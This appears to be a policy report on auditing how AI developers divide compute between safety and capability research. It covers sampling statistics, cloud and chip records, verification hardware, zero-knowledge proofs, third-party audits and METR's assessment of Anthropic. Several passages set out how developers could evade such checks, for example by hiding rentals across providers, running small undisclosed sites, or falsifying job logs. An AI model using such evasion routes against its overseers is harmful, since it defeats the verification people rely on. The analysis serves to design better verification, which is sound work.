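| Estimating idle time | Activity records from the machines | The idle share |
| Checking the report | All of these records, with access to staff who can explain them | The estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve |

Lifland considers the public report desirable but not essential. A regulator could enforce a rule using the auditor's findings alone. Rivals would still need to learn at least whether each company had complied before they could use the audit to decide how careful to be.

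### What a sample of 30 projects can show

The auditor cannot study every research project closely, and the public cannot see most of them. The published report would therefore describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the developer says have little effect on capability. The auditor could draw a sample the same way and read each project's full records.

Dean and Larsen would select projects for audit with probability proportional to the compute each uses. Suppose a developer declares 100 safety projects, and the largest, which uses a tenth of the safety compute, is really capability research. An auditor who picked 30 projects with equal odds would have a 30 percent chance of including it. Selecting in proportion to compute raises that chance to about 96 percent.

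The same calculation works if the misclassified compute belongs to many small projects. Let m be the fraction of the declared safety compute that the developer has misclassified. Each draw misses it with probability 1 − m. If the draws are independent, all 30 miss it with probability (1 − m)³⁰, so the chance of drawing at least one misclassified project is

1 − (1 − m)³⁰.

This is about 96 percent if the developer has misclassified 10 percent of its safety compute, but only about 45 percent if it has misclassified 2 percent.

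The auditor must also recognise the misclassified project after drawing it. If the auditor recognises such projects with probability r, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − (1 − rm)³⁰:

| Share of safety compute misclassified | Auditor always recognises it | Auditor recognises it half the time | Auditor recognises it one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 79% | 45% |
| 2% | 45% | 26% | 11% |

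Repeating the audit every two weeks gives the auditor more chances to catch a problem that one sample missed by chance. An auditor with a 26 percent chance of catching the problem in one report has about a 70 percent chance over four reports, if each is an independent attempt. But research projects can run for months, and an auditor who misjudges one in March because they don't understand the research may well misjudge it again in April, even with more sampling.

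People outside the company could help check which projects count as safety work. They would see only a description of each project, so mistakes would be harder to spot. But a rival's researchers might realise that a supposed safety experiment would improve a product, even if the auditor had missed it.

A sample of 30 projects gives only a rough measure of how much compute the developer has misclassified. A developer that had misclassified 9.5 percent of its safety compute would still have a 5 percent chance of passing with no misclassified projects in the sample. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misclassified project when the developer has misclassified 2 percent, the auditor would need to sample 149 projects.

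The hypothetical developer that reported 5 million safety hours, 2 million of them mislabelled, would almost certainly fail the test. On average, 12 of the 30 sampled projects would be mislabelled. If the auditor found exactly 12, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mislabelled fraction would run from 23 to 59 percent. The audit would then show that the developer's claim of a 10 percent safety share was false, but it could only narrow the true share to between about 4 and 8 percent of the research compute the developer reported.

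Larger samples also produce more disputes over honest labels. If an auditor wrongly objects to 2 percent of honest labels, about 45 percent of samples of 30 honestly labelled projects will include at least one false alarm. If rivals treated any such objection as cheating, the detection probability needed to deter cheating in the repeated game described earlier, with a discount factor of 0.8, would rise from 12.5 to about 81 percent. Rivals would do better to react only when the estimated error rate is clearly higher than honest disagreement would produce. Developers could also avoid some disputes by following Westover and Sheffield and counting doubtful projects as capability research from the start.

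The published sample covers only research that the developer says has little effect on capability, so it cannot reveal capability work that the developer has reported as customer service or idle time. Those categories are larger than safety research in Dean and Larsen's example, so an auditor would have to sample them separately.

### What an error of 6 percent means

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown. Developers would have a strong incentive to evade a limit on capability research, and the procedure depends heavily on records that they create. Dean and Larsen's diagram of the procedure marks seven kinds of attack, most of them on job logging. They are particularly concerned about capability research that a company does on outside compute or puts in the wrong category. Executives might also lie, or a group of staff might falsify records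 without the leadership's knowledge.

They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. They don't specify in their summary what the 6 percent is a share of. The percentages in their example are all shares of total compute, so it most likely means 6 percentage points of total compute. It could also mean 6 percent of the compute that the developer reports as something other than capability research, or 6 percent of each reported figure.

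The choice makes a large difference to small categories. The table gives the worst case for two declarations. The first is based on Dean and Larsen's example, in which 4 percent of compute goes to research with little effect on capability, and assumes that all of this is safety research. In the second, a developer reports using 15 percent of its compute for capability research, exactly the limit under a hypothetical cap.

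| What the 6% is a share of | Lowest true value of a declared 4% safety share | Highest true value of a declared 15% capability share |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 0% | 21% |
| Compute reported as something other than capability research | About 2% | About 20% |
| The reported figure itself | About 3.8% | About 15.9% |

If the error is 6 points of total compute, an audit could not distinguish a safety share of 4 percent from zero, or reliably rank a developer with 4 percent above one with 2 percent. The 6 percent that Anthropic reported was a share of its research compute. If a company used 68 percent of its chips for research, as in Dean and Larsen's example, this would be about 4 percent of all compute, which is also within the error. The AI Futures Project proposes a starting minimum of around 5 percent, which would have the same problem. The project's later minimum of 25 percent would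 be easier to enforce, because a developer that reported meeting it would have a true share of at least 19 percent.

A cap on capability research would still be useful with an error this large. If the cap were 15 percent, a developer that reported using 15 percent of its compute this way might actually be using 21 percent. But that is less than a third of the 66 percent in the example without a slowdown, so an audit could confirm that the company had made a large cut. A regulator that wanted to be confident that actual use was below 15 percent could set the reported limit at 9 percent.

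Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI very rapidly, by about a year. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail. The 6 percent estimate is therefore better treated as a target for auditors than as an accuracy they have achieved.

An auditor might still be able to verify a small safety share more precisely than the company's full compute split. The auditor can confirm that a developer devotes 4 percent of its compute to safety by examining only the jobs in that 4 percent, but confirming that capability research takes no more than 15 percent requires checking that none of the other 85 percent is capability research labeled as something else. A 6-point error in the full split could come mostly from customer traffic or idle machines and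 barely affect the safety figure.

For example, if an auditor checked thirty safety projects and found them all correctly labelled, this would suggest that the developer had misclassified no more than about a tenth of its safety compute. A declared share of 4 percent would then be at least 3.6 percent, provided that the auditor could recognise capability research and the total was accurate. A report that gave a separate error rate for each category would therefore be more useful for comparing safety shares than one that gave a single overall rate.

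### Do nearly all pacing rules need a compute split?

Lifland argues that nearly every pacing rule short of shutting off the chips needs a VCAD. The argument starts from the premise that every such rule must be able to restrict some input to AI research. A cap on research compute clearly does this. A rule that requires a safeguard, such as monitoring AI agents, also needs a way to stop companies from continuing without it. It might ban large training runs until the safeguard is in place, and someone would then have to check that no data centre was running one.

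The rest of the argument is that a company could use unmonitored chips to break almost any such restriction. Under a deployment lag, for example, a developer may use only older models for AI research. The auditor must tell internal jobs from customers' jobs and check that no internal job runs a newer model. The auditor must also check that the company's researchers are not getting help from a newer model through a customer account or a rival's product. Neither check is worth much unless the auditor can account for all the compute.

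Lifland expressed medium confidence in these arguments. Just over a week later, Dean and Larsen made a slightly weaker claim. They wrote that something like VCAD is "evidently needed" for restrictions on compute, but called it "highly desirable" for other restrictions and for safeguards.

The argument makes a convincing case for accounting for all compute, but a less convincing one for dividing it by purpose, because a rule can require the first without the second. The clearest example is the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, which would temporarily make companies use all their compute to serve outside customers with existing models. An auditor would have to check that the customers were real and that the company was not training on their data or on AI-generated data from other firms. Nobody would have to decide whether a research project was about safety, because there would be no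 research jobs.

*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes technical checks that could support a rule of this kind. An inspector might confirm that work came from a permitted model by rerunning a sample of it or by using cryptographic proofs. Each job either passes or fails, depending on whether it runs a permitted model. The inspector would still need a way to detect undeclared compute. Lui supports work on these checks but warns against putting most of the effort into them. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is harder, but would let some training continue.

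Even these technical checks may not be available in time. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert who posts as David (in Somerville), concludes the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Lifland allows this exception, which requires no compute split but also stops useful work on those chips, including safety research.

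The AI Futures Project suggests a deployment lag, under which AI research could use only models that are at least nine months old. An auditor would have to decide whether a model was helping with AI research, which is easier than deciding whether the research was for safety or capability. But the auditor would have to make the harder decision too if the rule exempted safety research, as the AI Futures Project would ideally like.

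In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. They were replying to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who prefers to block the internal use of new models. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two policies, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more effect in the long run. But they think the policies are close enough in merit that advocates should choose whichever is significantly more feasible, if one is. If a classified compute split proved too hard to audit, that would be a reason to choose the lag.

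Some rules can be checked using public information. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a minimum time between a developer's major releases. Outsiders could check the release dates and test whether each new model was capable enough to count as a major release, without any records of the developer's compute. This rule is easy to verify because it does not restrict what happens inside the company, so the developer could keep training better models between releases and use them internally to speed up its research.

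Governments could also try to slow AI progress by taxing AI use or stopping the construction of data centres. Tax inspectors would need records of how much customers used the models, while anyone can see a data centre being built. But *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues that both measures have significant downsides. It recommends a hard cap on research compute as the first restriction, which would require an auditor to separate research from other uses.

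A rule that depends on a compute split may not always need auditors. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers, combined with legal protection for them and harsh penalties for companies, might be enough to verify how much compute serves outside customers, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access to the companies. Whistleblowers would probably be less useful for checking the share of compute spent on safety, because staff can honestly disagree about which projects count.

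Lifland's strongest reason for checking more than training runs is that researchers can keep improving their methods while training is paused. When training resumes, the company can apply all the improvements at once, and capability may jump. Someone could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. Preventing this build-up requires limits on the experiments that lead to better methods. Those experiments may use the same chips and much of the same code as safety research, so the auditor still has to classify research by purpose. A minimum safety share requires the same judgement, unless the rule instead requires the company to publish the work.

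## Finding undeclared compute and checking work without exposing secrets

An auditor can check every job in a developer's log and still miss work done on chips that the log leaves out. To find those chips, the auditor needs access to the developer's suppliers, buildings and machines. The same access could help a rival copy the developer's methods or break into its systems, so a developer may refuse an inspection even if its log is complete.

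### The conflict between openness and secrecy

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to make sure it doesn't. Inspections have to catch cheating often enough to make it unprofitable, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

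Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because, according to Coe and Vaynman, it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers did agree to limit large warships, because their spies could count the ships without inspections.

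The repeated game between two developers described earlier shows how the two requirements can conflict. With a discount factor of 0.8, an inspection must have at least a 12.5 percent chance of catching cheating to deter it. A developer that openly leaves the agreement gains 1 at once and loses 8 later, a net loss of 7, so it stays. Suppose it also learns a rival's secrets from inspections and can exploit them only by leaving. It will then leave if those secrets are worth more than 7.

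Let q be the chance that an inspection detects cheating, and suppose the secrets it reveals are worth 40q. Inspections are safe if q is at most 17.5 percent and deter cheating if q is at least 12.5 percent, so any value in that range supports an agreement. If the secrets are worth 80q, the safe limit drops to 8.75 percent, which is too low to deter cheating, so no level of inspection supports an agreement.

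The severity of the conflict depends on which other secrets an inspector would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning it into warheads. Inspectors could check the first at a few large plants, but checking the second might require access to many military bases.

Counting an AI developer's chips reveals the size of its operations but little about its methods, so it is more like inspecting the plants. Classifying its research is more like inspecting the bases, because the auditor has to read the code. An idea that makes training much cheaper might take up only a few lines, which the auditor could memorise.

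Companies can reduce the risk of exposing secrets by hiring an auditor who sees the records and tells rivals only the result. The auditor's staff might still leak secrets or go to work for a competitor, and rival states may not agree on an auditor. Several technical tools would let someone check the work while seeing less of it.

### Accounting for a developer's chips

An auditor can start from the sellers' records, because very few companies make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's data to show how much such records can reveal. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings for just 15 percent, though it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, but that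 about a million might stay unaccounted for.

The auditor also needs cloud providers' records, because a chip's owner may rent it to someone else. Providers already log the type of chip and the hours each customer uses for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such records as usable now. Their main weakness is that each provider records only its own customers' use, and none records the chips that a developer runs itself.

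The hypothetical developer described earlier left 20 million rented chip-hours out of its report. That is about 2,300 chips running all year, which would draw roughly 2.3 megawatts. Nobody would notice that from outside the building, but the rental would be obvious on the provider's invoices. To hide it, the developer could rent through another company or split the work among several providers. Providers would therefore have to check who controls each account, and someone would have to combine their records.

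Physical signs help mainly in finding large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and none below. But a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, with cooling units much like those on ordinary shops and offices.

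Electricity records have a similar limit. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw a large, steady load, as AI data centers do. A site using only 100 kilowatts looks like any mid-sized business. Ansari adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

Each source of information leaves different gaps:

| Source | What it can show | What it would miss |
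|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | How many chips each company bought | Who uses them now, and chips that someone resold or smuggled |
| Cloud providers' records | Chip-hours that the developer rented | Chips it owns, and accounts in other names |
| Data-centre inspections | Whether the declared chips are there, and whether there are others | Other sites, and changes between visits |
| Satellite images and power records | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Smaller or disguised sites, and who is using the chips |
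| Whistleblowers | Secret rentals and false records | Schemes that only a few loyal people know about |

Whether the gaps matter depends on the rule. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would add only 0.6 percent to Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and would barely change the company's safety share. A site with 100,000 would add nearly 6 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can fully rule out a hidden site of that size, although hiding one would be difficult. When comparing American developers, unreported rentals in well-known data centres are probably a bigger problem than secret buildings.

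A ban on training dangerous models is harder to enforce. As methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given capability, so smaller sites become dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of enforcement, such as tracking new chips and monitoring known ones.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking declared uses of compute and checking that there are no undeclared ones. For declared uses, a verifier must confirm that the models and outputs came from the process the developer described, then test whether the models, data and code meet the rules. For undeclared uses, the verifier must account for everything that known data centres do and check that there are no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.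 The plan covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it would not apply to small projects.

They propose six layers, each of which could eventually verify compliance without the others:

- security features in the chips, which could record what the chips do
- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
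- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each missed half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, only one violation in eight would get past all three. But a small group of loyal staff could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but they expect that cheats could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

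To detect hidden training, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to the power supply of a single H200 chip. Software first learned what the probe's readings looked like during declared work, when the chip was either running a finished model or idle. It then detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

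The method fails if the recordings of declared work are incomplete or the operator has tampered with them. Kimpson also used a very small model and did not test the method against an operator who adapts to the detector. Such a sensor would help little in checking a safety share, because safety and capability research can both involve training.

Harack, Trager and colleagues studied the same problem in the same year in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. They assumed a hard case, in which developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and treaties may cover even secret military uses of AI. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

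Baker and colleagues put more weight on having several independent layers, while Harack and colleagues describe one scheme that combines two new kinds of infrastructure. Each data centre would contain simple devices built only for verification. A separate data centre, already inspected by both sides, would analyse the sensitive records and release only the results. The two reports overlap on the devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) groups one report's network taps with the other's "digital perimeters", since both use a computing cluster's traffic instead of relying on its chips.

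Confidential computing means processing data without letting the machine's operator read it. This can be done either in the shared data centre or with security features already built into some chips, including the H100. These features may be good enough for commercial work of low sensitivity, but for military secrets, both sides would want to inspect the machines themselves first.

### Re-running a random part of the work

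The simplest technical check is to repeat some of the developer's work and see whether the result matches. It relies on a hash, a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

When a job ends, the developer sends the auditor a hash of the job's full record, including the program, its inputs and its outputs. The auditor learns nothing about the job from the hash, but the developer can no longer alter the record unnoticed. The auditor later picks some jobs at random and asks for their records. The auditor checks each record against its hash, then reruns the program on the same inputs and compares the outputs. For a long training run, the developer saves copies of the model along the way, and the auditor repeats the training between two of them.

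Auditors can limit the compute they need by re-running only a random sample of jobs. If one job record in a thousand is false, an auditor who re-runs 3,000 jobs has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. For a developer with a million jobs of equal size, re-running them would take 0.3 percent of the original compute.

Even an honest developer's results may not match exactly, because chips round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips do billions of such additions, and their order can vary between runs.

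One solution is to accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a system that requires the hashes of the recorded data to match exactly but allows a small tolerance in the recalculated numbers. If the tolerance is too large, a developer can hide changes within it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions a prototype that solves the problem of varying results for models in use.

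Re-running also exposes the code and data to whoever does it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes re-running the sampled jobs in rooms with no outside network connection. Its design does not need chips that both sides trust. Network taps would collect the evidence. If a developer left a job out of its log, the taps might still record traffic that matched no declared job.

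An undeclared program could also stay in a machine's memory and send very little data. Inspectors might deal with this by having the operator wipe the memory and prove that it is empty. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, estimates that this takes about 24 hours for a system built on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mainly because writing to the disks is slow. Skipping the disks would cut the time to about 43 minutes, but the operator could then hide a program on them.

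Even a perfect match shows only that the developer described the job correctly. The auditor would still have to decide whether the job was safety research.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area inside a processor. It encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner cannot easily read what it is processing. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret signing key. When a program starts, the chip calculates the program's hash and uses the key to sign a statement, called an attestation, that this program is running. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key from the manufacturer.

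*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this technology to test an AI model when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. The developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the test questions because the developer could train the model to answer them.

In this system, both parties first check an attestation that the sealed area is running the agreed software. They then encrypt the model and the test so only the sealed area can read them, and upload both. The sealed area runs the test and releases the score with a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. A public log stores the statement, which customers can later use to confirm that the model answering them is the one that received the score.

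Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors (CPUs) instead of AI chips (GPUs), so they had to compress the model. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on unsealed CPUs and the uncompressed model on a GPU:

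| | Sealed CPU | Unsealed CPU | Unsealed GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Sealing the CPU slowed the model by only about a tenth but roughly doubled the cost, mostly because the sealed version needed a larger machine. Using a CPU instead of a GPU made far more difference. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that ratio matches the unsealed CPU. By the prices in the table, the sealed version cost about 48 times as much. A million-token test would take more than six days and cost $58 on the sealed CPU, compared with under an hour and a half and $1.20 on the GPU.

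Schnabl and colleagues expect that using GPUs with built-in sealing could reduce the overhead to about five times. That would be acceptable for many safety tests, which use little compute compared with training. The method would let a developer prove that it ran a particular test on the model it released, but not that the test was good.

Sealed hardware could also help check a developer's compute split. If every chip attested which program it ran, the developer could not swap in a different program later. An agreed classifier might read the job records inside a sealed area and publish only the totals. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists this kind of confidential analysis by AI models as a question for future research.

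But anyone who uses an attestation has to trust the manufacturer, since whoever holds the signing keys could forge one. An attacker with physical access to the chip may be able to extract its secrets, for instance by measuring its power use precisely. Scale is another obstacle, because training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs, and Ansari reported in April 2026 that sealed GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several. *AViD Workshop 2026* similarly describes current versions as typically unsuitable for the largest models.

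### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. Unlike an attestation, the proof doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer, because it relies on mathematics.

A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a friend who cannot tell the colours apart. You want to convince your friend that the balls differ without revealing which is red. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is almost certain that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

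For an AI model, the secret is its parameters. The developer first publishes a hash of them. It then generates a proof that a model matching this hash gives a certain answer to a certain prompt. The auditor checks the proof using the hash, the prompt and the answer, without seeing the parameters.

Producing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, but researchers have been closing the gap. *AViD Workshop 2026* says proofs that keep pace with frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. Some groups are also working on proofs of how much computation a training run used, which would be more directly useful for verifying a compute report.

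Random sampling could make even proofs that take a lot of compute useful, but only for detecting very large violations. Suppose a proof takes a million times as much compute as the work it covers, and a developer sets aside 0.1 percent of its compute for proofs. It could then prove one token in every billion. If the developer had falsified a billion tokens, an auditor who chose the sample at random would have about a 63 percent chance of catching it. If it had falsified only a million, the chance would be 0.1 percent.

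Like the other two tools, a zero-knowledge proof covers only the work that the developer declares, so someone still has to count the chips.

### What was ready in late 2026

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. Sensors and network taps have also moved from proposals to early experiments. The last two columns of this table are a judgement based on how much the parties trust each other's courts, auditors and chip suppliers:

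| Tool | State in late 2026 | Between companies in one country | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and cloud records | Ready | Essential | Useful, but a state could falsify its own |
| On-site inspections | Ready | Needed to check the records | Needed, with strict limits on what inspectors see |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready | Useful | Useful, but a state may punish informants |
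| Sealed hardware | Ready for small jobs | Useful for private tests | Too dependent on the manufacturer to use alone |
| Re-running samples | In pilot projects | Useful for disputed jobs | Probably needed |
| Network taps and sensors | Prototypes | Mostly unnecessary | Probably needed |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Mainly research | Unnecessary | Useful if they become cheap enough |

Companies in the same country can rely on its courts. A regulator can demand a cloud provider's invoices, and a manager who falsifies them may face prosecution. Ansari expects companies that want to evade the rules to do so mainly by altering software or disguising their work, and thinks current techniques could in principle deal with such attacks on the hardware. An auditor who can read the records and question staff may not need advanced cryptography.

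Rival states have no court that both must obey, and China would have little reason to trust an attestation signed with an American manufacturer's key. Ansari points out that a state could also take chips apart and modify them, although doing this to thousands would be impractical. A hidden weakness added during design or manufacturing is a greater danger, because it would affect every chip made from that design or in that factory. Ansari therefore argues that treaty hardware needs to make tampering detectable, which is easier than making it impossible.

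Engineers have begun to build complete systems. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the start-up's project to install verification equipment on 16 H100s in a working research cluster. A government-funded institute will try to defeat the equipment, using a test plan that Lucid Computing does not see in advance. The partners have agreed to publish the results even if the institute succeeds.

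Lucid Computing acknowledges that its system cannot detect undeclared compute and is not good enough for a treaty. It also cites Amodo Design, which rated both the security of the servers used for re-running and the physical security of the equipment as behind schedule. According to those ratings, nobody had yet begun adversarial testing of the re-running method.

Building the checks into new chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. An auditor could start verifying American developers' safety shares before then, using job logs, cloud invoices and visits to data centres.

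## Outside auditors and claims about safety practices

Job logs and invoices can show how much compute a developer uses for safety research. They show less about its practices, such as whether staff finish testing a new model before they start using it, or whether a review board ever stops a launch. A rival deciding how careful to be would want to know both. In 2026, a few outside organisations began examining these practices from inside frontier developers, on terms they negotiated with each company.

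### What it takes to check one claim

Suppose a developer announces, "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before using it internally." An auditor could not verify this claim as worded. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and their researchers may try some of them the same day. "Every model" could mean every checkpoint or only those the company names and releases. "Using it internally" could include a researcher's ten-minute trial, or begin only when AI agents start working on the company's code. The auditor needs a more precise claim, such as a promise to complete a named set of biology and hacking tests on a checkpoint before more than 20 employees, or any automated system, can run it.

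Companies seldom make claims this precise. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that their statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but writes in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks outside investigators should for now put less effort into confirming companies' claims and more into producing new evidence. That seems right for claims about how dangerous a model is, but claims about procedures are easier to make precise, as the example shows.

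The auditor then needs access to the right records. If a company puts 40 models into use but hands over only 36 test reports, each dated before its model went into use, an auditor who reads only those reports will find nothing wrong. To find the other four models, the auditor has to list every model on the system that controls which models staff can run, and look for a test matching each one. The auditor must also confirm that the company tested the same version it used, for example by comparing the hashes of the two files.

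Access is only useful to an auditor who understands the tests. A developer could ask a model once for help with a pathogen, get a refusal and record a pass. A competent auditor would know that a determined user would rephrase the request many times, and would ask whether the testers had done the same.

The auditor must also be independent, because one that gets most of its income from the developer has a reason to overlook the four untested models. Even an honest auditor is of little use to rivals if its contract forbids it to disclose that those models were untested.

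### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed a scheme they call frontier AI auditing to meet these requirements. A third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep, secure access to information that the company does not publish.

An audit under this scheme covers the whole company, including its hardware, security and decision-making. Auditors consider four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

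Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The third column of this table applies the levels to the invented claim about testing:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | How an auditor might check the testing claim | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about one system | Read the test reports for one model and repeat some of the tests | The best current practice, recommended for frontier AI generally |
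| 2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, about the company as a whole | Compare the models in use with the test records, and interview staff | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions still | Collect the usage records directly from the machines | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough direct evidence to rule out significant deception | Establish that no model ran outside those records | Not yet feasible |

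Auditors need more access at higher levels. This may include access to the models' internals, the training process, governance records, interviews with staff and the allocation of compute, so the same auditor could also check a developer's safety share. To protect secrets, a company might let only part of the audit team read certain documents, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly.

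An audit can go out of date within days. If the developer had tested all 40 of its models in March, the claim would become false as soon as staff started using an untested 41st in April. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically if one stops being true. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance, periodically. They would also return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily.

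Who should pay auditors is less settled. When a company pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. In the meantime, they would require auditors to disclose financial ties and set a waiting period for anyone moving between an auditor and a developer, in either direction. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

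Someone would also have to supervise the auditors. The proposed model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. A similar nonprofit for AI could withdraw accreditation from auditors that did poor work, and the government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards.

There is some evidence that outside scrutiny improves practice. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. But audits take money and time, so if only careful companies commission them, those companies are at a disadvantage to their rivals. The same problem discourages safety investment. Wide participation in audits would remove this disadvantage.

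### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough published outside verification at a frontier developer in 2026 was probably METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. Although METR measured the pace of research, it faced the problems that any auditor of safety spending or practice would face.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

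The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

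Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. The models of racing described earlier partly support this reason, since rivals that learn a leader's methods can catch up. But a company could give the same reason to avoid publishing something embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell from the redacted text which motive applied.

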